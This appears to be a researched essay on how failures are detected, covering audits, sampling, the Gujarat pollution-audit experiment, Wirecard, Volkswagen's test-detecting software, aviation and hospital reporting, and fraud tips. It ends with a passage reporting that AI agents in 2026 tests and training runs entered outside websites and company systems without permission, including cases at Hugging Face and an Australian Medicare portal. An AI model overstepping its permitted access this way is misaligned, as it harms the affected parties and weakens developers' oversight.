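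Auditors must ask managers and directors what they know about fraud, and managers must state in writing that they have disclosed it. A dishonest manager can lie, but if two people give inconsistent answers, the auditor has to find out why. The IAASB ordinarily treats even a small fraud by senior managers as material, because it casts doubt on everything else they have told the auditor.

An auditor who suspects fraud must tell the appropriate managers, and also the board if managers may be involved. The law and her profession's ethical rules determine whether she must tell anyone outside the company.

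Auditors' duties are much lighter for forgery. An auditor who has reason to doubt a document must investigate it, but the IAASB does not require her to run tests designed to find forgeries. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's American fraud standard, states that an audit "rarely involves" authenticating documents and that auditors are not expected to be experts at it. The PCAOB also warns that an outsider colluding with managers may send the auditor a false confirmation.

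Both boards accept that a properly planned and performed audit can miss a material fraud. The IAASB considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter records and override controls. Yet it gives managers and directors the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud.

Many failures also fall outside the audit. According to the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, American law requires procedures for detecting illegal acts that would have a "direct and material effect" on the amounts in the accounts. A factory that secretly poisons a river may have accurate accounts until somebody fines it, so a clean audit opinion is very little evidence that the factory isn't polluting.

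### How many records an auditor has to read

Suppose a share f of a company's records are bad, and an auditor draws n of them at random. Each draw misses the bad records with probability 1 − f, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To find the sample that gives a 95% chance, set this expression equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

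n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the records are bad, n is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 records. For small f, n is close to 3/f.

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the total number of records. If the company had only 1,000 records and 10 were bad, a sample of 258 would be enough, because the auditor never draws the same record twice.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record she reads. If she recognises each one with probability r, f becomes r × f. For example, if 1% of records are bad and she recognises 30% of the bad ones, the effective rate is 0.3%, and she needs to read 998 records.

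| Share of records that are bad | Sample needed if she recognises every bad record | Sample needed if she recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

These samples give a good chance of finding at least one bad record, but not of finding them all. If the 30% of forgeries the auditor recognises are the clumsy ones, she could read every record and still miss all the skilful ones.

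A random sample of records is also a poor way to find a single large fraud. If one false entry worth $1 billion sits among 10,000 entries, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. Auditors of company accounts therefore test the largest entries one by one, or give each dollar, instead of each entry, the same chance of selection.

No sample size helps if the auditee withholds the bad records. In the formula, f is the share of bad records among those the auditor can draw, which may differ from the share among all records. If the clinic removes the files of the 16 patients whose complications the surgeon hid, 944 files recording no complication remain. The auditor will find no bad records even by reading all 944, because f is now zero and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for every n.

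The auditor can notice that files are missing only by starting from another record. The theatre log lists 1,000 operations and the clinic has given her 984 files, so she can ask for the other 16. If the clinic has doctored the log too, she might start from the pharmacy's antibiotic orders or the insurer's list of payments. The check works best with a list that the auditee did not write. The IAASB has a similar requirement for journal entries, where auditors must get evidence that the list they test from is complete.

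### When polluters chose their own auditors

An auditor who finds a failure may still decide not to report it. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

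Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, a conflict of interest that also arises when AI developers pay their own evaluators. Auditors did need technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of 24,000 (about $480), so some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

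*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in changing these incentives, covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the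 next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, auditors had reported 7% of readings for suspended particles (soot and dust) as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

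The economists considered innocent explanations for this bunching. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit where plants could easily meet it. In either case, the engineers' readings would also have bunched just below the limit, but they did not.

The table covers all eight pollutants. The percentages for the reformed system follow from the published estimates.

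| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audit reports | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the engineers found, compared with about 86% as many under the reformed system. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest at the reformed plants, so the improvement can't simply be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

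### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors measured the plants' emissions. Duflo and colleagues left out plants that were also in a separate inspection experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audits than at the others, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution barely changed.

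Biochemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen waste water uses up in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191. If this measure fell by the same number of standard deviations as water pollutants did on average, the drop would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit.

Even so, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and many of them probably remained well above the limit. The regulator's habits explain this fairly well, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less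 than one and a half times the limit.

The emissions result is weaker than the result on false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the economists cap the most extreme values, the estimate falls from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14. They believe the high readings are real, because the same plants had long records of violations.

Audits also can't expose a plant that never files an audit report. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, even under the reform. The economists suspect that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file.

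### Why nobody knows which reform worked

The reformed plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It included only 473 plants, too few to split into enough groups to test each part separately.

The parts also depend on one another. Even with central payment, a plant that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Higher pay without back-checks might just give the auditor more money to keep or pass back to the plant. Adding up the separate effects would therefore be misleading, even if someone had measured them.

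Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, auditors' readings at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while readings at the other plants did not. This suggests the bonus helped, but it was not randomly assigned, and something else might have changed at the same time. A recent back-check also seemed to make auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected one.

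The method should transfer best to claims that a second team can measure again, as when an engineer returns to the same chimney ten days later. It should transfer less well to valuations, because two honest accountants may disagree about what a struggling subsidiary is worth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books. They also warn that, over more than two years, back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

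### The missing cash at Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its auditor, EY, gave it clean opinions for about a decade, including one on its 2018 accounts. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of cash in trust accounts, about a quarter of the company's total assets. It said there were signs that somebody had given EY false balance confirmations. Four days later, the management board said the money probably did not exist, and within the week the company filed for insolvency.

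The *Financial Times* reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash to confirm the balance directly. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee who ran the accounts. If that is right, the evidence came from the people with the most reason to forge it, and another year of the same checks would have added almost nothing. A bigger sample would not have helped either, because any auditor would already test a cash balance of this size.

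EY argued that it had faced an elaborate fraud involving people at several institutions around the world, and that even a very thorough audit may not uncover such collusion. The standards support the general point about collusion. But in 2023 the German audit regulator ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest audit clients, such as listed companies.

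Asking a bank directly would probably have exposed the problem at Wirecard years earlier. By June 2020 the missing money was supposed to be in the Philippines, and the two banks named in the documents said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client.

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate after press reports questioned the company's business. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify about €1 billion of the trust account balances. It had not proved fraud, and it complained that Wirecard's outside partners had not cooperated fully. But it reported the missing evidence as a finding, whereas EY had accepted weak evidence and given a clean opinion.

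American rules on auditing cash have since become stricter. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Adopts New Standard for the Auditor’s Use of Confirmation* (2023), auditors must confirm cash that a third party holds, or get reliable evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source. The PCAOB's rule covers accounting years ending on or after 15 June 2025. RSM's *AICPA issues new auditing standard on confirmations* describes a similar rule from the American Institute of CPAs, for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028. These rules make it harder for a company to pass off its own paperwork as outside evidence, though a dishonest bank employee could still confirm a balance that doesn't exist.

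### Volkswagen's cars and the official test

Car emissions tests have the same parts as an audit. The manufacturer claims that a model meets the legal limit, and the official test checks the claim in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In the United States, manufacturers run most of these tests themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them.

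The EPA's notice of violation to Volkswagen, dated 18 September 2015, describes software that detected when a car was being tested from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but weakened them on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen had sold nearly half a million such cars in the United States since 2008.

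In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and accepted a statement of facts about the scheme. The statement traces the software to 2006, when supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and attract enough buyers.

The laboratory readings were accurate, and nobody had to forge a document or bribe an inspector. But the readings covered only how the cars behaved in the laboratory, so the EPA could have run the same test on every Volkswagen diesel in the country without identifying any that exceeded emissions limits on the road.

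Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on the road, in cities, over hills and along motorways. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

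Two cars were enough, and one would have been sufficient, because every car of the type had the software and would fail once the software could no longer detect the measurement. The equipment was much less precise than a laboratory's, but the excess was so large that this hardly mattered.

Detection took about six years from the first sales, and disclosure took another 16 months. The road tests had shown that emissions were too high but not why, so Volkswagen could keep offering explanations, such as technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the update and found that it had done little. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California had refused to approve its 2016 models until it explained the high emissions.

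Plant operators in Gujarat could have done something similar without any software. They knew when the auditor was coming, so they could switch on their air filters or run the boiler more gently that day. Honest auditors would then have accurately reported emissions far below the plant's usual level. The obvious remedy is unannounced visits. The PCAOB lists surprise stock counts and cash counts among the ways an auditor can respond to a risk of fraud. Unannounced visits work only if nothing else, such as a request for a visitor's pass the day before, reveals them in advance.

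### Failures that audits prevent

Auditors are the first to expose only a minority of known corporate frauds, but their defenders argue that this is the wrong measure, because a manager who expects an audit may never start a fraud, and deterred frauds aren't recorded. ICPAK's *Auditors Responsibility to Consider Fraud*, a manual from Kenya's institute of accountants, argues more cautiously that an audit may deter fraud but that the auditor isn't responsible for preventing it.

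The argument is sound in principle. Suppose a purely self-interested manager would gain G from a fraud, would lose L if caught, and thinks the chance of being caught is d. The manager is deterred when d × L exceeds G. If d is one-third, roughly the estimate based on Arthur Andersen's former clients, the loss must be more than three times the gain to deter fraud.

Deterrence can even make a good audit look useless. Suppose 100 managers are tempted to commit fraud, and each would lose five times the gain if caught, so a chance of detection above 20% deters them. Sixty could commit only a crude fraud, which an audit has a 60% chance of finding. The other 40 could commit a skilful fraud, which an audit has a 1 in 15 chance of finding. Only those 40 commit fraud, and auditors catch two or three of them, or about 7%, although the audit has prevented 60 other frauds.

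Detection figures can't settle whether audits deter fraud. The same figures would appear if audits deterred nobody and the country had only 40 managers tempted to commit fraud, all of them skilful at hiding it. To test deterrence, researchers have to vary the auditing and measure people's conduct independently of the auditors.

The fall in emissions in Duflo and colleagues' Gujarat study is good evidence that audits can deter pollution. But the study compared plants under a new audit system with plants under the old one, where about 44% of readings broke the limit after more than a decade of compulsory auditing. Plants changed their behaviour because they expected truthful reports to reach a regulator that punished the worst offenders. The argument that audits deter is therefore much weaker when the auditee can replace the auditor or when the findings have no consequences.

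It also does little about the skilful 40. Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what the official test involved, so they designed software to beat it instead of a cleaner car. If they had expected road measurements, the same reasoning might have led them not to cheat.

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes another direct test, in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials in some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the materials had cost. The threat of an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28% of the total to 20%.

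That is a substantial effect, but most of the losses remained even when an audit was certain. Villages that expected an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, which a check of receipts and building materials would not reveal.

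## Incident reports and tips compared with independent search

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the road projects themselves. Some villages sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money, and some also handed out anonymous comment forms. Less wage money went missing, probably because labourers knew what they had earned. Losses of building materials barely changed, and few villagers could have judged how much gravel was missing from under a finished road.

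Incident reports and tips are useful because they come from people close to a failure, but those people can report only what they recognise as wrong. Unlike an incident report, a tip can come from anyone who suspects wrongdoing. Hospital researchers have searched patients' records themselves to measure how much incident reports miss. The evidence for fraud is weaker, because investigators have mostly counted how known cases came to light.

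### How pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the two flights among the origins of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which passes such warnings to the whole industry.

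The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and in 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead. The FAA still helps pay for the system, but NASA (2021) describes itself as an "honest-broker" that does not tell the FAA who filed a report.

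Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA on paper or online. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the strip of the form with the name and date as proof of filing, and destroys the original. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, nobody had breached this confidentiality in more than 30 years. However, NASA first screens reports for crimes and accidents, which it refers to the authorities.

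The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. It may still learn about the same mistake from radar or a controller, and can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
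4. The pilot can prove that he sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it.

This immunity is useful only to a pilot who thinks the FAA might find out anyway. Similarly, companies had reason to disclose violations to the Environmental Protection Agency only if they thought the agency might find out anyway. A pilot who has deliberately broken a rule gains no protection by reporting it, and neither does one with a recent violation. ASRS is therefore much less likely to expose reckless pilots than to reveal honest mistakes.

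When an analyst spots a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, since it has no power to order a correction. In 2023, for example, it warned the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct the charts. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Many of the other reports go into a public database, which researchers and accident investigators can search.

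### Why the number of reports is not a failure rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The count depends on how much people fly and how readily they report, as well as on how often things go wrong, so this 22-fold increase does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was back up to 106,087 by 2023.

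The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people have often mistaken these reports for a statistically valid dataset. In a hospital, the same mistake could lead managers to punish an improvement. Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients one year and staff report 14% of the cases. The next year it harms 80, but after a training course staff report 28%. Reports rise from 14 to about 22, although harm has fallen by a fifth.

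A low rate of reporting matters less when many people meet the same hazard. If 500 crews use a faulty chart and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.3%, and one report may be enough to get the chart fixed. A failure that only one crew sees still has just a 1% chance of being reported. A scheme like ASRS can therefore be very good at finding shared hazards even if it misses nearly all individual mistakes.

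### How much harm hospitals' own systems miss

To find out what a reporting system misses, researchers need a second way of finding the same events. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, reviewed the records of 795 adults who stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. Trained reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, that might indicate harm from treatment. When they found one, they investigated further, and doctors made the final judgement.

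This review found 354 harmful events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contributed four, and an automated search of diagnosis codes contributed 35. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so they weren't obviously negligent about reporting.

The three counts add up to the study's total of 393 events, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. In the second case, staff may have reported more than four events. A separate check at one hospital still supports the general picture. A local team there read everything available about each patient, including records from before and after the stay. The trigger review had identified 94.9% of the patients this search found had been harmed, and the hospital's reporting system had identified none.

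Most of the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), which had no such stake in the tool, ran a stronger test. It randomly sampled 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Nurses and coders screened the patients' records, and doctors then identified 302 harmful events.

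For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators described each patient harm event to the hospital where it had happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. In all, 189 hospitals answered about 293 events. Every hospital had a reporting system, but those systems had captured only 40 of the events, or 14%.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst cases, and had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included one from septic shock and four from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs. HHS OIG acknowledges that the 14% figure may be too low, because some hospitals may have lost reports in the intervening two years or been unwilling to hand them over.

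In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the investigators found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and 154 hospitals supplied information about 266 of those events.

| Study | Patients | Events compared | Share that hospitals' own systems captured |
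|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 795 at three hospitals, 2004 | 393 | 1% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 780 Medicare patients, 2008 | 293 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770 Medicare patients, 2018 | 266 | About 35% |

Hospitals definitely captured only about 35% of patient harm events in the latest study. They missed 49%, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%. News reports that compared the 49% with the 86% missed in the earlier study therefore made the improvement look too large.

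The rise from 14% to 35% doesn't prove that staff report more, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often captured events by manually reviewing medical records, according to OR Manager (2025). Part of the rise may therefore come from hospitals searching for harm themselves.

### Did staff hide the harm or fail to recognise it?

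In the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators to explain each missed event. For 62% of all events, the administrators said staff had probably not thought there was anything to report, for example because they had seen no error or had regarded the harm as a normal side effect. Some harms were so common that staff had stopped thinking of them as events. The 62% includes 5% of cases in which symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

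The remaining 25% of events were of a kind staff usually reported. The administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed a colleague would file the report, much as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Under the definitions used here, most of these were unnoticed failures. Doctors and nurses had treated the injuries and written about them in the notes, but nobody had recognised them as harm caused by treatment. Reporting seems to depend a good deal on what staff learn to look for. Hospitals put a lot of effort into preventing falls, and staff had reported every fall in the sample, but they had reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections.

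The later study had similar findings. Hospital staff did not consider the outcome harm in 46% of missed events, often because it was a known complication. In another 20%, according to OR Manager, they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's illness.

This evidence could understate concealment. The administrators were guessing at other people's reasons about two years later, and one who suspected a cover-up might not have told a federal inspector so. The reviewers also relied on the patients' notes, so they might have missed an injury that a surgeon deliberately left out.

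Many hospital workers fear blame. HealthExec's *OIG: Adverse events widespread, but hospitals fail to report* describes a survey of 567,703 staff at 1,128 hospitals, in which 54% of respondents said that when someone reports an event, it feels as if the person is being written up, not the problem.

Even so, giving hospital staff the kind of immunity pilots receive would probably solve only part of the problem. HHS OIG calculated that hospitals would have captured 38% of events if staff had reported every event of a type they normally report. If the administrators classified the events correctly, immunity would not have led staff to report the other 62%, because people don't fear punishment for events they regard as normal. A clear list of reportable harms would help more. HHS OIG recommended such a list in 2012, and in 2025 it was still asking federal agencies to agree on common definitions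 of harm.

Hospitals would not want staff to spend equal effort on every event. Some harm is unavoidable, and HHS OIG judged only 43% of the 2018 events preventable. A hospital that captured every serious error but missed mild, unavoidable side effects would have a very good reporting system despite a low overall reporting rate. However, deaths were also missed, so it is unlikely that many hospitals fit this description.

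Reports also don't guarantee a response. Of the 40 events that hospitals captured in the 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change in policy. In the later study, hospitals captured 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, but they reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

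### How tips expose fraud

Fraud is deliberate, unlike a missed side effect, and the person who commits it usually tries to hide it. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The association's members investigated these cases in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

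A tip was the first sign of fraud in 43% of cases. Internal audit exposed 15%, management review 13% and external audit only about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, so an organisation that opens its reporting line only to staff could miss many warnings.

External auditors also took longer to expose fraud, a median of 18 months, compared with 12 months for tips and six or seven for surveillance and automated monitoring. As with cartels, these figures cover only the cases that someone eventually found.

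The 43% is the share of detected frauds that were exposed by tips, not the probability that a fraud leads to a tip. If there were three undetected frauds for every detected one, tips would have exposed about 11% of all frauds. The survey also leaves out suspicions that a manager ignored or dealt with quietly, because its cases come from professional investigators.

Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines probably take other precautions too, which may explain part of the difference. But hotlines are cheap, and it is plausible that they help organisations detect fraud sooner and lose less.

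### Who exposes large corporate frauds

Most of the cases in the ACFE survey involve theft or misuse of an employer's assets, and only 6% involve false accounts. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) gives better evidence on large frauds against shareholders. In it, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who later used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden, traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

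The company itself revealed the problem in about a third of the cases. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC only 7%.

The economists explain this pattern partly by access to information. Employees and industry regulators learn about a company through their ordinary work, without having to search for fraud. Shareholders can lose a great deal of money, but they see little beyond the published accounts, and they exposed only about 3% of the frauds.

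Access doesn't help if speaking up ruins an employee's career. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. This figure may overstate how often this happens, because employees whose complaints end quietly rarely become known. But people deciding whether to speak up probably hear about the same well-known cases.

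A reward can make up for some of what employees lose by exposing fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Health care employees can often hope for such a reward because the government pays for much of American health care. They exposed 41% of the frauds in their industry, while employees exposed 14% in industries where the government buys little.

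Health care may differ in other ways, since a billing clerk can see directly that her employer is charging for treatment nobody received. But the gap is large enough that rewards probably have an effect. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that frivolous lawsuits were more common in health care, although critics worry that rewards encourage baseless accusations.

Rewards work best for large frauds. If an employee expects to lose $500,000 in future earnings by speaking up, and thinks her case has a 10% chance of success, the reward must exceed $5 million to cover that loss on average. If the reward is 15–30% of the money recovered, the government would need to recover about $17 million to $33 million. For smaller recoveries, protecting her job would probably do more to persuade her.

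### Does a low share of first detections make audits useless?

The share of frauds that auditors expose first can understate how many they would find on their own, because tips expose some frauds before the auditor looks. Suppose 100 frauds begin just after a yearly audit, and tips expose 60 of them before the next audit. If the auditor has a one-third chance of finding each of the remaining 40, she finds about 13, or 18% of the 73 known frauds. Without the tips, she would have found about 33.

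Tips and audits may also depend on each other. A bookkeeper might report her manager only after an auditor asks about an invoice, and the survey would probably record that case as a tip. The figures also leave out any frauds that audits deterred.

Even allowing for these points, external audits look like a weak defence against theft by employees. In the ACFE survey, 44% of frauds lasted more than a year, so an organisation with yearly audits would have had at least one during such a fraud. If every organisation had yearly audits, and these were the first to expose 2% of all cases, they exposed at most 2/44 of the frauds they had a chance to find, or about one in 20. If only two-thirds of the organisations had yearly audits, the maximum would be about 7%.

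This is probably because external auditors aren't looking for frauds of this size. A theft of $104,000 is far too small to matter to someone who relies on the accounts of a large company. Among cases with detailed loss figures, the frauds that auditors exposed had a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those exposed by tips.

Auditors do better against the kind of fraud they are supposed to find. They account for 10% of detections of large corporate frauds, five times their share in the ACFE survey, although the two figures come from different periods and methods. An investor can reasonably treat a clean audit as some evidence that the accounts are sound, but a small business owner should not treat it as evidence that the cashier is honest.

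### How the methods combine

The delays in the table come from different kinds of failure, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed.

| | Complaints | Incident reports | Tips | External audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Victims, relatives and customers | People involved in the event | Employees, customers, suppliers | The organisation's records, and outside measurements or confirmations |
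| What triggers them | Someone feels wronged and knows where to complain | Someone recognises an event as reportable | Someone suspects wrongdoing and risks speaking up | A schedule, a random choice or a warning |
| Typical delay | Often years, if several people suffer before one complains | Days, if anyone files at all | A median of 12 months for employee fraud | A median of 18 months for employee fraud |
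| What defeats them | Victims who are unaware, dependent or dead | Harm that staff regard as normal, and fear of blame | Small conspiracies, retaliation and managers who ignore warnings | Forged or missing records, and auditors who depend on the auditee |
| What they are good for | Misconduct that the victim experiences directly | Hazards that many people meet, and details of how an event happened | Deliberate wrongdoing that insiders can see | Patterns that no single witness can see, and checks on the other methods |

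Incident reports, tips and independent search miss failures for different reasons, so an organisation usually gains more by adding a different method than by repeating the one it has. Suppose a hospital has 50 concealed failures and 50 unnoticed ones. A tip line exposes 20 of the concealed failures and none of the unnoticed ones. A review of patients' records exposes 5 of the concealed failures and 40 of the unnoticed ones.

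If the two work independently, together they expose 63 of the 100 failures, including 23 of the concealed ones. Two independent record reviews would expose about 58, but only nine or ten of the concealed ones. Even nine or ten is too high an estimate, because a second reviewer would probably accept the same falsified notes as the first.

A tip can also tell an auditor where to look. A random sample of 299 entries will probably miss one false entry among 10,000, but if an accountant names the right account, the auditor doesn't need the sample and can supply the proof that the accountant lacks. The auditor still has to examine the right evidence. Police had a good tip about Harold Shipman, but their investigation failed because they checked the wrong records.

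Airlines already combine automatic search with voluntary reports. Many analyse the data their aircraft record on every flight, which can show that a crew descended too fast but not why. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many of these flight-data programmes give crews an incentive to write a report when the data may have triggered an alert. Hospital administrators likewise told HHS OIG that they valued staff reports because the people who were there could describe circumstances that other methods missed.

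The most useful way to combine incident reports with independent search may be to audit whether the reports are complete. An auditor would search a random sample of patients' records for harm, then check how many of the events staff had already reported. HHS OIG did this nationally, and an accreditor could do it at a single large hospital. At the rate of harm in the 2012 study, reading about 260 patients' records would yield 100 events. If staff had reported 14 of them, the auditor could estimate that the reporting system captured 14% of harm, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

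The hospital could use that estimate to infer the number of harmful events from its report count. If staff filed 140 reports of actual harm in a year, each about a different event, the true number of events would be around 1,000, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 670 to 2,000. Without the audit, the hospital might believe that it was 140.

The audit would also let a regulator penalise hospitals for harm that the auditor found and staff had not reported, which would give managers a reason to encourage reporting. Penalties based on the number of reports filed give hospitals a reason to discourage it. Each report would need a reliable date so that a hospital could not backdate missing reports after learning which patients the auditor had chosen. As in Gujarat, a second reviewer could recheck some of the auditor's records.

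In 2012, hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that they mainly looked at how a hospital used its incident reports, and would examine how it collected them only if a problem emerged. A hospital whose staff reported very little could therefore pass by handling those few reports well. In 2025, HHS OIG recommended that the federal agency that runs Medicare require hospital inspectors to prioritise the rule that hospitals must track and analyse harm. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it as unimplemented that November.

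## How AI developers' undisclosed failures came to light

AI companies test their models as agents, programs that use a computer by themselves to complete a task. In 2026, agents in some of these tests and in training runs got into outside websites and company systems without permission. The companies record what their agents do, so they hold evidence of such failures, but someone still has to read the records and recognise what went wrong.

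The table lists the main cases. Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and Irregular, a security company, test AI models. A dash marks an unclear date or detail.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
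| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, but OpenAI's role only on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
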